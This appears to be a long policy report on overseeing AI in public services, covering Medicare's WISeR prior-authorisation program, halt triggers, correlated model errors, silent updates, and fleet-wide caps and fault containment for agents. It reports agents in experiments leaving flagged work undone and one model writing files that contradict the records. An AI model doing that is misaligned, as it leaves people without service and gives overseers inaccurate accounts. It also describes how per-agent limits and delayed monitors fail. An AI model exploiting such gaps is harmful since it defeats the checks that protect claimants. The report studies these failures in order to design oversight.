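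| Wrongful denials | Wrongful approvals | Total denials | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 300 | 0 |
| 43 | 0 | 343 | 43 |
| 30 | 30 | 300 | 60 |
| 210 | 210 | 300 | 420 |

The last row is what would happen, on average, if the company drew 300 names from a hat.

Faults in a rule engine often push results in one direction. Michigan's logic trees treated every failure to respond as fraud, so the number of fraud findings soared. Varied errors are more likely to cancel out in the totals. For example, a model that misreads medical notes might miss a failed course of physiotherapy that would have justified one treatment and an infection that would have ruled out another, so that one error favors denial and the other approval. If language models make mistakes of this kind, the trigger can still be used on them, but a month in which it doesn't fire is weaker evidence that all is well.

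Splitting the count by treatment can expose some of these errors. Suppose half of the 1,000 requests are for injections and half are for skin substitutes, and all 30 wrongful denials concern injections while all 30 wrongful approvals concern skin substitutes. The overall denial rate stays at 30%, but the rate for injections rises to 36% and the rate for skin substitutes falls to 24%, each a change of almost three standard deviations. The trigger has to respond to falls as well as rises.

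Smaller groups can reveal even more. Edgerly's wife said his pain clinic had told her that all its requests for this injection had failed, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used*. Her account is second-hand but would be easy to check. If the normal denial rate were 30%, ten denials in a row would happen by chance about six times in a million.

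More groups also mean more false alarms. Thirteen services in six states make 78 weekly rates, and limits set three standard deviations above and below normal would produce about 11 alarms a year by chance. That is manageable if an alarm starts an audit, but not if each one stops the program.

If wrongful approvals and wrongful denials cancel out within one service at one clinic, the agency can't detect them by splitting the count more finely. Reversals can help because doctors challenge denials, while nobody challenges an approval. If the denial rate holds steady but more denials are reversed on resubmission, the system may be making both kinds of mistake. This signal takes longer to appear. Suppose reviewers normally reverse 220 denials in every 1,000 requests, and doctors overturn 20 of the 30 extra wrongful denials. The rise would take about 4,000 requests to reach three standard deviations.

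Only an audit of approved cases would find wrongful approvals, so some triggers use the error rate that auditors report instead of the outcome rate.

### What happens to the queue

Once a halt trigger fires, someone has to decide what happens to the people waiting. Innovaccer faced this problem before the program started. About a month before launch, it warned CMS that its software lacked some functions and that it hadn't fully tested the rest. CMS kept the start date, so Innovaccer said it would approve every request until the software was ready, calling this "the only path available".

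The alternative was to let requests queue. Suppose a company receives 300 requests a day and its staff can handle 60 without the software. After a ten-day stop, 2,400 requests are waiting. If the repaired system can process 360 a day, the queue shrinks by only 60 a day and takes 40 working days to clear. If the company answers in order, a request that arrives on the day of the restart waits nearly seven working days, more than twice the limit. The time to clear a queue is its length divided by the spare daily capacity, so an agency that buys software just fast enough for normal demand can't stop it for long without causing long delays.

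Default approval would cover all 3,000 requests that arrive during the stop. If reviewers would finally have denied 16% of them, as in Texas, Medicare might pay for 480 treatments it would otherwise have refused. This is close to how Medicare worked before 2026, and because the approvals are provisional, it can still refuse a bill that doesn't meet its requirements. The larger risk is to patients, because nobody can undo an unnecessary operation. An agency could approve injections by default and reserve the 60 staff reviews a day for surgery and implants.

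Doctors also have to be notified of default approvals. In March feedback about Innovaccer, one provider described waiting more than six weeks for a tracking number, and others described patients crying in pain. It is unclear from EFF's account whether Innovaccer approved everything as planned. If it did, some of those patients were waiting only for paperwork.

A combined denial rate can also hide one company's denials if another company approves everything. If Innovaccer in Ohio and Virtix in Washington each handled 1,000 requests, and Innovaccer denied none while Virtix denied 520, the combined rate would be an unremarkable 26%. CMS should therefore set a trigger for each company.

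A simpler safeguard would treat any request as approved if the company hasn't answered within 72 hours. The company would then lose its chance of a fee if it delayed, and the patient wouldn't spend longer in pain. An overloaded company would let some wasteful care through, but no request could wait 83 days for an answer. The safeguard matters more if CMS extends the program to the services it considered in a 2025 planning document, including cancer treatment and air ambulances.

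### Payment as a control

CMS pays each company a share of what Medicare saves when a denied request doesn't lead to a paid bill. The formula multiplies the number of those denials by the average past payment for the service, then subtracts the portion that Medicare's contractors would have refused anyway. HEALTH CARE un-covered puts the companies' share at up to 25%.

KFF found that nerve stimulator services cost Medicare an average of $17,200 each in 2024. If contractors previously refused 3% of them, one lasting denial would earn the reviewing company up to 0.25 × 0.97 × $17,200, or about $4,170, while an approval would earn it nothing. CMS's actuary warned that the companies had "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible".

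CMS takes the fee back if the doctor wins on appeal, and it withholds the fee for up to a year while a resubmitted request is pending. These corrections work when doctors persist, but the company keeps the fee for every wrongful denial that a patient or doctor gives up on. CMS also cuts payments for low quality scores, which depend partly on audits of the companies' decisions. According to the guide that EFF obtained, that cut is only 5% to 10%. A company that loses 10% of its fees can recover the money by making 11% more denials that are not overturned, since 1 / 0.9 is 1.11.

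To make a wrongful denial unprofitable, the expected penalty has to exceed the fee. If auditors recheck 5% of denials and always recognise a wrongful one, the fine must be at least 20 times the fee, or about $83,000 in the nerve stimulator example. If they recognise only 80% of wrongful denials, the fine must be at least 25 times the fee. An agency could avoid such large fines by applying the audit result to the whole caseload. If 12% of the sampled denials were wrong, it would withhold 12% of all fees, or more if it also wanted to punish errors.

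Paying a fixed amount per review would remove the reward for denying. Medicare's regional contractors are already paid in roughly this way, since CMS covers the cost of their reviews. But a company on a fixed fee could earn its fees fastest by approving everything, so an agency would have to audit approvals more closely. Auditors should therefore look hardest for the kind of error that the payment method rewards.

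Withholding fees is also a weak threat against a company that isn't denying requests. In February, CMS warned Innovaccer that it would lose payments if it missed its deadlines. If the company was approving every request at the time, as it had planned, CMS had few fees to withhold.

### Whether Congress will stop the program

Congress can halt WISeR altogether. On 12 May 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that CMS should have submitted the program to Congress before starting it. Democrats then introduced a resolution to repeal the program, but in July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up the resolution.

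The Republican-led House Appropriations Committee had approved a ban on funding for the program a month earlier. That bill stalled, and Congress instead passed a temporary spending law that leaves WISeR running and expires on 11 December. More than 60 members of Congress have asked CMS to wind the program down by the end of the year, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *CMS Slaps Its Own A.I. Contractor in Controversial WISeR Program*. Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January.

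EFF's lawsuit seeks only records, which CMS is still handing over, so it won't stop the program. CMS plans to add services and continue the program until the end of 2031.

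## Experiments that give agents public-service records

The published records from WISeR do not show whether the companies' software repeats its mistakes or makes new ones each time. The earlier calculations for asylum summaries and Nevada's drafts mostly assumed that a language model's errors vary. Researchers can test this by giving one model the same files many times, or many models the same questions. Two experiments have tried the first approach, one with invented public-service records and one with real ones.

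### What agents did with a folder of files

For *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) built four folders of invented records: a city's budget round in which residents propose projects, a hospital's ward staffing plan, a college's course catalogue and a programme for monitoring waterways. Each folder contained unfinished work, such as a pending review or a gap in the data, and the researchers could check any solution against the files. An expert in each field reviewed the corresponding folder for realism.

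Ten models worked as agents that could list, read and write files, run simple code and declare themselves finished, with a limit of 50 turns. Three of the four instructions were open-ended, such as "Do what you want." The fourth asked for a short text file summarising the folder. The experiment ran each combination of model, folder and instruction 15 times, for a total of 2,400 runs.

Under the open instructions, agents read the records in 96.9% of runs but produced something, either by writing or by setting themselves a task, in only 18.7%. With the set task, 86% produced something, but only half had read the records they were summarising. Not reading the records is a less serious failure than it sounds, because a list of the files with a line about each would arguably satisfy the instruction.

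A person told to do what they want might also do nothing, so the researchers added 600 runs with an instruction that a busy manager might give: "Have a look at the files and see what needs doing." The new instruction made little difference. Five of the ten models wrote nothing in any of their 60 runs. One of those five, GLM-4.5-Air, mentioned at least one piece of unfinished work in every run and did none of it.

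The exception was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which worked on the unfinished items in 87% of its directed runs. In 35% of its directed runs, it also wrote at least one file that contradicted the records, for example by giving a wrong budget figure. No other model did this in the directed runs. With 60 runs, Claude's true rate could be from about 24% to 48%. One wrong number was enough to mark the whole run, so this rate doesn't show that the model was careless with each figure. If each figure had a 2% chance of being wrong, about 40% of reports with 25 figures would contain at least one mistake.

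Apertus-8B, a small European model, scored higher than Sonnet on the paper's measure of production (77% of directed runs against 40%), but half of its runs produced only filler. The measure also undercounts production, since 90% of Sonnet's directed runs left a file. An agency that relied on this measure alone to track agents' work would have ranked the two models in the wrong order.

The experiment's percentages are a poor forecast for a newer agent connected to a live case system. Nothing happened in the folders while the agents worked. No colleague replied and no deadline passed, so an agent that responds well to events would look idle. The agents also could not ask questions. In 32% of the open-ended runs, the model wrote in its reasoning that it needed an instruction, which the experiment could only count as inaction. Most of the models were small or old, and Sonnet 4.5 ran through different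 software from the rest.

Kozachek and Srivastava reran one instruction in the budget folder with all ten models, though two were served differently in the rerun and one of those was a newer version. Nine of the ten kept the same most frequent outcome. In a separate test with two small models, rewording the instruction never changed what kind of output each produced, but it changed the rates a great deal. Qwen2.5-7B replied that it needed an instruction in 60% of its runs on the course catalogue. One rewording with the same meaning lowered this to 0%, and another raised it to 100%.

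In this experiment, Sonnet's wrong figures behaved like varied errors, because nobody could have predicted which reports would contain them. The tendency of five models to do nothing was completely predictable, so the missing work behaved like a systematic error.

### Ranking households for housing help

The second experiment used real records from St. Louis, where people without homes answer a questionnaire and an official score based on their answers helps decide who gets scarce housing. In *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) asked language models to rank people instead. The data were confidential, so they used Llama-3-8B (which Colorado's researchers also used) and DeepSeek-7B, two models small enough to run on their own machines.

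The models compared households two at a time and named the one in greater need. The researchers drew about 40% of all possible pairs, so each of the 325 single adults was compared with roughly 130 others, and an algorithm turned the models' choices into a full ranking. They ran the procedure twice with each model. The table gives the rank correlation between the two runs, which is 1 when the orders are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

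| Group | Households | Llama, first run against second | DeepSeek, first run against second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single adults | 325 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Families | 698 | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| Young people | 561 | 0.20 | 0.03 |

Suppose the city had housing for 65 of the 325 single adults. With a correlation of 0.25, and assuming the underlying scores follow a bell curve, only about 20 of them would be in the top 65 both times, compared with 13 by chance.

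Some of the disagreement could come from drawing different pairs in each run, but probably not much. A model that consistently judged some households needier than others would rank them in nearly the same order after 130 comparisons each. More likely, the models' choices depended only weakly on the households.

The rankings hardly matched the official scores either, with correlations between −0.20 and 0.22. The models weren't necessarily wrong, since critics say the official questionnaire is biased. Pokharel and colleagues also tested how well each ranking predicted which households later received intensive help. For single adults, the main official score placed a household that received help above one that didn't about 69% of the time. Llama did so 62% of the time and DeepSeek 51% or 52%, where chance is 50%. For families and young people, neither the models nor the scores did much better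 than chance, probably in part because help depended on which homes were free.

The study gives no figure for agreement between the two models' rankings. A smaller test in the same paper ran eight models, including GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0, ten times on each of ten pairs of households. Each model mostly gave the same answer when shown the same pair again, but the principle behind its answers seemed to change from one pair to the next. When the researchers showed the models only each household's predicted risk of becoming homeless again, seven of them leaned towards the lower-risk household, while GPT-3.5 almost always chose the higher-risk one. An agency that replaced one of these models with another could unintentionally reverse its housing policy.

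A system can repeat its answers without following a rule. MiDAS in Michigan repeated its answers and followed a rule. The larger models in the St. Louis test repeated their answers on each pair but followed no rule that an auditor could have written down, and the two small models did not produce stable rankings.

### Why repeated runs differ at fixed settings

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It scores every possible next token, converts the scores into probabilities and usually draws a token at random according to those probabilities. Raising a setting called temperature makes low-scoring tokens more likely to be drawn, and at zero the software always takes the highest-scoring token. In principle, a model at temperature zero should therefore give the same output for the same input, as a rule engine does.

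It often doesn't, because of rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. With three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A model does an enormous number of additions for every token.

Rounding alone would not make the results vary, because adding the same numbers in the same order always gives the same answer. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that one large calculation, repeated a thousand times on a graphics chip, gave identical results. Results vary because servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size affects the order of the additions. The load on the server also varies unpredictably, according to a passage from the same work quoted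 by Willison (2025). A claimant's result could therefore depend on how many other people were using the service at that moment.

The differences are tiny and matter only when two tokens have almost equal scores. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that the effect on token probabilities was significant between 0.2 and 0.8 and negligible near 0 or 1. An agency should therefore get the same result each time in clear cases, but may not in borderline ones. But one different word near the start can change the rest of the text. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found this especially pronounced in reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. The problem has persisted through several generations of software, and *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) still describes outputs that change with the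 batch at temperature zero.

Agents add further sources of variation. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) lists them by layer, from the random draw through the server to the documents, databases and websites that the agent consults. Fixing the random draw doesn't keep a database row unchanged or stop a website from timing out. To replay a run, an agency has to store the model version, the settings and everything the model received at each step, including search results and tool replies. An agency can also control the batches if it runs the model on its own machines, but usually not if it rents the model from a cloud provider, in which case a replay will reproduce most of the clear cases and some of the close ones.

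### Mistakes that models share

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that language models often make the same mistakes. In a collection of multiple-choice results from 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. In a second collection, covering 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors.

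Two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often than other pairs, but only by about 7 percentage points in the larger collection and 2 in the other. One Google model and one from Writer, a company with no publicly stated link to Google, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Both findings weaken the advice to have a model from a different maker check the work.

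Suppose a model gets 200 of 1,000 questions wrong. A second model, used as a checker, would get 100 wrong, including 80 that the first model also missed. If the two give the same wrong answer on 60% of those 80, the checker passes 48 wrong answers. It also fails 20 correct answers, on the questions that only it gets wrong. It therefore reports 172 failures, or 17.2%, when the true rate is 20%. Kim and colleagues found that checkers did overrate models less accurate than themselves. Human checks on a random part of the passed outputs would expose such errors.

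Later work found similar results. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 305 multiple-choice questions. Models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. However, there were only five questions that every model got wrong, and at least one of them referred to a document the models had not received. A document missing from an agency's files would cause the same kind of shared failure, whichever model the agency chose.

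*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, against 0.1 to 0.3 in earlier studies of human forecasters. Averaging three forecasts with equally large errors reduces the variance of the error by only 15% if the correlation is 0.77, compared with 53% if it is 0.2. Some of the correlation between the models may come from events that nobody could have foreseen, so it probably overstates how much they share the same faults.

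Shared mistakes matter most to someone who asks for a second opinion. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers, each using a randomly chosen model to pick the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if each employer had picked at random. Some of those applicants were no doubt weak candidates, so the gap isn't all error. But a claimant who appeals one model's recommendation to another model may get much the same judgement.

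### Changes that reach every case at once

An edit to an agent's instructions affects every later case, and so does a new version of the model. *Read and Ignore* showed how large the effect of a harmless-looking rewording can be. The agency may not know that the model has changed, because providers update hosted models without changing the address that customers' software connects to (*Test Before You Deploy*, 2026). *Silent Updates* (2026) uses the term "silent update" for any undisclosed change that materially alters what users see, including a change to a safety filter or to the rules that route requests between models.

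Updating to a more accurate model can still harm particular people. Suppose the old version gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong, and the new one fixes 70 of those but makes errors in 50 cases the old one got right. The error rate falls from 10% to 8%, and an audit would show an improvement, but 50 people are worse off. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found such losses in updates that raised average accuracy. No single signal, such as the new model's confidence in its answer, predicted which cases would get worse.

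Staff can find them by running both versions on the same cases. *RADE* (2026) proposes measuring the share of a fixed test set whose outcome differs between versions. In the example it would be 12%, so with 400 test cases staff would have about 48 to examine. The measure covers only the type of outcome, such as approve or refuse, so it would miss a case where the new version still refuses a claim but cites a repealed statute.

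Some outcomes change from run to run even when nothing has been altered. If 2% of outcomes in a set of 300 cases change overnight for this reason, an agency should expect about six changes, and a halt trigger set at 14 would rarely fire by accident. An update that changed 12% of outcomes would produce about 36 changes. Running this test every night would reveal most large silent updates within a day and take almost no staff time.

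Models used as scorers have the same weakness. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) studied models that judge whether a document answers a search query and found that newer versions got some judgements wrong that older ones had got right. Minor updates caused fewer of these losses, but a prompt that led the model through a multi-step rubric made those losses considerably more common. This is awkward for agencies because a detailed marking scheme looks more careful.

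For a language model, as for a rule engine, the result of an audit expires with the next change. An agency should treat every new version and every edited instruction as a fresh launch, with the cap back in place until a new sample has passed. (Many agents can also react to one event at the same moment, a problem that only a simulation of a whole fleet can show.)

Faults that arrive with an update begin on a known date, so an agency that logs the version and the instructions with every decision can list everyone whose case might be affected. The list will be complete, though it will include many people whose decisions were right. Reproducing the old decisions is harder because it requires the old snapshot of the model to still be running. *Silent Updates* points out that a provider may tie its rules to a named snapshot without promising to keep it running.

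### How much of the risk is varied

No study has measured the split between varied and systematic errors for a system in live use at a public agency. The results on shared mistakes allow a rough estimate. Suppose some share of the wrong answers comes from a pull towards one particular wrong option, and in the rest the models pick wrong options at random. Correcting the observed agreement for chance, in the same way as Cohen's kappa, gives

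(0.60 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) = 0.40

for the first collection studied by Kim's team and 0.34 for the second. The Colombian results give about 0.80 if they count agreement in the same way, which is uncertain. So perhaps a third to four fifths of the errors on these tests had a cause that would recur. The range comes from exam questions answered by different models, and the St. Louis rankings show that small models can be far less consistent on real files.

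A reasonable working assumption is that about half of a language model's wrong outputs are systematic in this sense. Systematic faults account for a larger share of the danger, because they include all the faults that could harm thousands of people before anyone notices, such as a bad update, a poor instruction or work that never gets done. The premise that language-model errors are varied therefore holds for only about half of them, and the rest repeat without any written condition that an auditor could read.

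An agency can measure how much of its own system's error is random and how much is consistent. Suppose an audit finds that 20% of outputs are wrong. Each case might have a one in five chance of going wrong on any run, or the same fifth of cases might go wrong every time. Staff can run each audited case five times and take the majority answer. The error rate falls to about 6% if the errors are random and stays at 20% if the same cases always fail. Once a scorer has settled the right answer for a case, the extra runs cost almost nothing.

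| Kind of error | What a random audit can do | What replay can do |
|---|---|---|
| Differs from run to run | Measure the rate, but not locate other cases | Give a new answer that may be wrong in its turn; several runs help |
| Recurs in similar cases, with no written condition | Measure the rate; several examples may suggest the condition | Repeat the error; another model may repeat it too |
| Begins with an update or an edited instruction | Find it only if the sample comes from after the change | List affected cases by date and rerun them, if the old version survives |
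| Work left undone | Find nothing if the sample contains only finished work | Redo the work, once someone knows that it is missing |

### Finding work that nobody did

An audit that samples decisions misses the cases an agent overlooks, because the agent makes no decision on them. If an agent handles 970 of 1,000 claims correctly and never opens the other 30, auditors could check all 970 and find no errors. In half of the open-ended runs in *Read and Ignore*, the agent wrote nothing and gave no reason, so a supervisor would have nothing to find.

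Counting only errors also favours models that do little. Kozachek and Srivastava describe how their university used the test to choose an assistant for advising applicants. The university treated false statements, attempts to get round limits and invalid actions as failures, and marked models down for filler. It chose Mistral-Small-2603, which had written nothing in any of its 60 directed runs. That may be a sensible choice for an assistant that answers specific questions, but it would be a bad one for an agent meant to notice overdue reviews.

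The simplest remedy is to sample from cases received instead of decisions issued, so that the 30 unopened claims are as likely to be selected as the rest. Comparing the lists of cases and decisions every day is better, since it finds all 30 without any judgement about quality. Tracking each case against a deadline also finds them. The 83-day wait in the WISeR records was easy to identify because Medicare had set a limit of 72 hours.

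A lower limit on a halt trigger, like the one suggested for Nevada's correction rate, can also reveal missing work. If an agent normally refers 100 of 2,000 weekly cases to staff, the number would rarely fall below about 70 by chance. A week with 40 referrals should start an audit, even though nobody has complained and the shorter queue looks like an improvement.

Staff can also plant a few files with a known problem, such as two records that disagree about a claimant's income, and count how often the agent acts on it, much as Nevada could plant errors in its drafts. The method in *Read and Ignore* suits this because its folders already contain unfinished work with known solutions. Testing one model on one folder costs about $3 and takes roughly two hours. An agency should build the folder from its own kind of records, because how often each of the same ten models read files in a nearly empty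 folder barely predicted how often it read the public-service records.

Finally, the agent should have to close every task with a status: done, nothing needed, or question for staff. In a third of the experiment's open-ended runs, the agent asked for instructions but had no channel for the request. A status can be false, so auditors should also sample cases marked "nothing needed".

These checks find cases that an agent ignored. Omissions inside a finished piece of work are harder to find, as the asylum summaries showed, and they may cluster in the cases that matter most. For *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) worked with a large Canadian child welfare agency on tools, including a Llama model, that track a family's progress through caseworkers' notes. The tools could signal progress and departures from the plan, but they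 missed developments that take a social worker's training to recognise, and caseworkers would have wanted help with those. A random audit would contain few such families. The agency could ask experienced caseworkers which kinds of case they find hardest, draw extra samples from those, and have someone read the notes without seeing the tool's output.

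## A simulated fleet of agents under individual and shared caps

Testing one agent thoroughly and limiting its output doesn't tell an agency what fifty copies will do at once. If an employer's payroll file has a wrong date in every row, each agent that reads it may find discrepancies in its own cases and send adverse notices. Every agent can stay within its limit while the total far exceeds what the agency expected. In *The Irreversibility Budget*, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026), of the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems, simulated this problem with agents that make purchases for a company instead of agents that handle cases.

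### Fifty buyers and one price alert

In the simulation, each of 50 agents buys for one product line. An agent may spend up to $50,000 per order, and a second limit restricts how often it can order. The company tolerates possible losses of $250,000 a day across the fleet. A typical order is worth about $15,000, and the company can recover on average 75% of the value of a bad order, so a typical order puts about $3,750 at risk.

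The simulated day has 1,000 steps. In a quiet step, each agent has a 1 in 2,000 chance of placing an order. Then an alert about a supplier's rising prices reaches all the agents, and for 50 steps the chance rises to 1 in 20. On average, the fleet would propose about 24 orders in the 950 quiet steps and 125 in the 50 busy ones.

The fleet exceeded the tolerated loss in all 300 runs, even though every order complied with the individual caps. Its exposure averaged about $600,000, or 2.4 times the tolerated loss. A fleet of ten agents stayed within the limit, but exposure reached 9.7 times the limit with 200 agents and 48 times, or $12 million, with 1,000. Exposure grew in proportion to the fleet because each added agent had its own full allowance.

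The simulated agents were random draws in a program, not language models, so the figures 2.4 and 48 depend on the probabilities the researchers chose. A milder alert would have produced smaller figures. But whatever the probabilities, a limit on each agent doesn't limit the total unless someone lowers it whenever the fleet grows.

It is harder to know whether real agents would react together. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler examined 38,452 public records of agents doing test tasks and found that the outside actions agents took, such as refunds or deletions, depended much more on the task than on the agent. Part of this evidence compares repeated attempts at the same task, where competent agents should act alike, so it is weaker evidence about fifty agents working on fifty different cases. However, Kim and colleagues found that models share mistakes, which makes a common reaction more plausible.

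### Charging a shared budget before each action

The alternative is a single budget for the whole fleet. Before an order goes out, software that the agent cannot alter works out a charge for it. The order goes ahead only if

*reserved* + *committed* + *charge* ≤ *budget*

Here *committed* is the total charge for completed orders, and *reserved* is the total for orders that the software has approved but that are still in progress. Without *reserved*, if two agents asked at the same moment and there was room for only one order, both would get approval.

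The charge is 52% of the order's value, a loss that only one order in 20 would exceed. A $15,000 order uses $7,800, so the $250,000 budget covers about 32 such orders. Each puts an average of $3,750 at risk, for a total of $120,000, or 0.48 of the tolerated loss. The simulation settled near the same fraction at every fleet size, and none of the 300 runs exceeded the limit. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) also charges a budget before each action, but its agents pass that budget down a chain of delegation, so this method would not restrain fifty agents working side by side.

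The shared budget achieved this by refusing orders. All the ordinary orders before the alert went through, but only 14% of those during the burst did. The burst also used up the budget, so later ordinary orders had to wait for the next day's allowance. A budget of twice the tolerated loss admitted more orders, but up to a third of runs then exceeded the limit.

Two adjustments recovered much of the lost work. When an approver could authorise up to 50 extra orders a day, 93% of the orders after the burst went through, which added $75,000 in exposure that the approver had knowingly accepted. In another test, a runaway workflow used up the shared budget, and another workflow could do only 48% of its work. Giving workflows their own limits within the shared budget raised that to 89%. An agency could likewise set separate limits for fraud findings and for missing paperwork, so that a burst of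 one doesn't block the other.

### A halt trigger that reads losses late

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler also tried a halt trigger that stopped the fleet once observed losses reached the tolerated amount. With instant information, exposure ended at 1.03 times the limit, because the trigger could count a loss only after an order had gone through. When the information arrived 50 steps late, exposure reached 2.2 times the limit.

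The burst lasted 50 steps, so the delayed trigger fired after most of the damage was done and reduced exposure only from 2.4 times the limit to 2.2. The harm done before a halt is roughly the harm per day multiplied by the days until someone notices. A halt trigger can therefore contain a slow fault even with slightly old information, but it does little against a burst that ends before the first reports arrive.

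### The same arithmetic for adverse notices

The study did not simulate a public agency, so applying its results to casework is an inference. In a hypothetical example, 50 agents are each allowed to send up to 20 adverse notices a day but normally send about three, or 150 in total. If a faulty data file pushes all of them to their limits, they send 1,000 a day.

If errors surface only through appeals, and the first results take 30 working days, the agents will send 30,000 notices before the halt. A shared cap of 200 a day would limit that to 6,000. The 30-day delay is an assumption and may be too short, since Michigan's claimants had that long just to file an appeal.

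| Working days until the halt | Notices sent under individual caps of 20 | Notices sent under a shared cap of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 200 |
| 5 | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| 30 | 30,000 | 6,000 |

An agency with no shared cap that found the fault within five days would send fewer notices than an agency that had the cap but waited 30 days for appeals. The cap is most useful if reaching it also starts an audit. If a fleet that normally sends 150 notices a day reached 200 before noon, staff would have a warning on the first day, much as they would from a trigger on Medicare's denial rates.

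The cap would also leave 800 notices a day waiting, or 24,000 after 30 days. A manager who raised the cap to clear the queue would only postpone the harm. Staff should audit a sample of the waiting notices before releasing any. Human sign-off can also limit a fleet, though less firmly than a fixed cap. In Nevada, the limit comes from the time referees have to read.

The agency also needs a single count, because if two servers each keep their own, each may release 200 notices. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler point out that a budget agents can spend twice provides information about the fleet but doesn't control it.

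### Why a count of notices is a poor measure of harm

A cap on the number of letters counts one reclaiming $60 in instalments the same as one stopping someone's only income. A cap low enough for the worst letters will hold up many mild ones, while a cap set for the mild ones will let through too many of the worst.

The simulation avoided this by weighting each type of order according to its likely loss after any recovery. When orders differed in how much money the company could recover, this allowed 1.8 times as much business as a flat cap on total order value, with the same safety. The ratio fell to 1.2 as the types of order became more alike. Adverse notices differ a great deal, so weighting them is probably worth the trouble.

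An agency could assign 1 point to reclaiming a small sum in instalments and 20 points to stopping all of someone's income. A daily cap of 200 points would then allow 200 small reclaims or 10 income stoppages. The weights should reflect the harm that remains after the agency corrects a mistake. Repaying a wrongly seized tax refund can undo most of the harm, but repaying lost income doesn't restore a lost tenancy.

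Setting the weights is a political judgement, and the unit that gets credit for money recovered shouldn't make it alone. If the agency is unsure, it should set them too high rather than too low. Halving the correct charges caused 32% of runs to exceed the tolerated loss, with no warning from the ledger. Quadrupling them let through only 5% of the value that agents proposed to spend, which is also harmful, but staff would notice it.

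Mohammadi and Bindschaedler leave open how to set charges when losses are linked. In one test, the event that caused the burst also cut the share of money the company could recover, from 75% to 25%. The average loss on a $15,000 order tripled to $11,250, but the budget still charged $7,800 for it. Exposure exceeded the limit in 59% of runs, although the ledger showed no breach. Raising the charges after software detected the burst helped only if detection was almost immediate. With a five-step delay, 39% of runs still exceeded the limit, and with a ten-step delay the detector was useless.

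Wrongful notices are linked in a similar way, because claimants rely on the same appeals system. An appeal can undo much of the harm if a judge hears it within weeks. When thousands of people appeal at once, each waits longer, as happened in Michigan. If a burst reduced the share of harm that appeals could undo from 75% to 25%, each wrongful notice would do three times as much lasting damage, and the cap of 200 would have to fall to 67 to keep the total the same. An agency can't measure that share during a burst, so it should set the ordinary cap assuming appeals will be slow.

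### Stopping an agent after others have read its work

Caps limit what leaves the agency, but agents also pass work to one another. One agent might summarise a medical form in the case notes, a second might use the summary to calculate a payment, and a third might draft the notice. If the first agent makes a mistake, stopping it still leaves the other two working from that mistake.

Zhan, Forough and colleagues (2026), in *AIRLOCK*, tested how much such a halt misses. They ran workflows in which seven agents shared tasks across three sites, planted a fault such as a wrong value, and then sent an alert naming the faulty output. They counted a run as clean if no protected action that depended on the fault, such as a command to a device, took effect after the alert. They compared several responses to the alert, including some built into existing agent software and two from their own system,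 AIRLOCK.

| Response to the alert | Clean runs out of 42 | Unaffected work kept (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel the faulty agent | 12 | 94% |
| Block the faulty agent's output | 0 | 100% |
| Cancel every agent | 42 | 0% |
| Trace who read the output and pause them | 42 | 83% |
| Trace who read the output and block only the actions that matter | 42 | 100% |

Blocking the output failed every time because other agents had already read it. AIRLOCK can trace the readers because agents exchange data and take outside actions only through software that logs each exchange. After an alert, the system follows the log from the faulty output to every agent that read it, then to every agent that read those agents' work. It can pause all of these agents, or let them continue without permission to take the protected actions.

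The agents in this comparison followed scripts, so Zhan's team could tell exactly which work the fault had affected. The team also ran 161 tests in which language models prepared meeting rooms from a shared calendar. In every test with a corrupted booking, the model that read the booking accepted it. Without containment, the agents then sent wrong lamp commands and announcements, but with AIRLOCK none took effect after the alert.

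The perfect score in the table depends on an alert that correctly identifies the source of the fault. In 36 further runs, the alert identified only a symptom, and the system, starting from there, contained the fault in 27. In the other nine, a mistake in the overall plan had also spread to branches of the work that the symptom did not lead to.

Tracing also can't undo an action that has already taken effect or correct errors in an agent's memory. In a separate test with a household assistant, the alert came after a wrong schedule had entered the assistant's memory. The assistant gave no correct answers in any of the 55 runs, however the researchers responded to the alert. An agency would have to clear the agent's memory as well as correct the file.

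AIRLOCK broke down with 63 agents, and only 1 of 22 runs was clean. In many runs the central log fell more than a minute behind, and actions took effect before the record of the reasons for them had arrived. A fleet of 50 could have the same problem. But if an agency held every adverse notice overnight, the log would have ample time to catch up, and a one-day delay rarely matters for a decision that takes money away.

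### What this means for shared case notes

Both officials and agents treat the case file as the record of what happened. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, warns that what an agent writes in tickets and shared records can outlast the task that produced it, and that later agents or people may treat it as settled evidence. Correcting the agent's own memory is then not enough.

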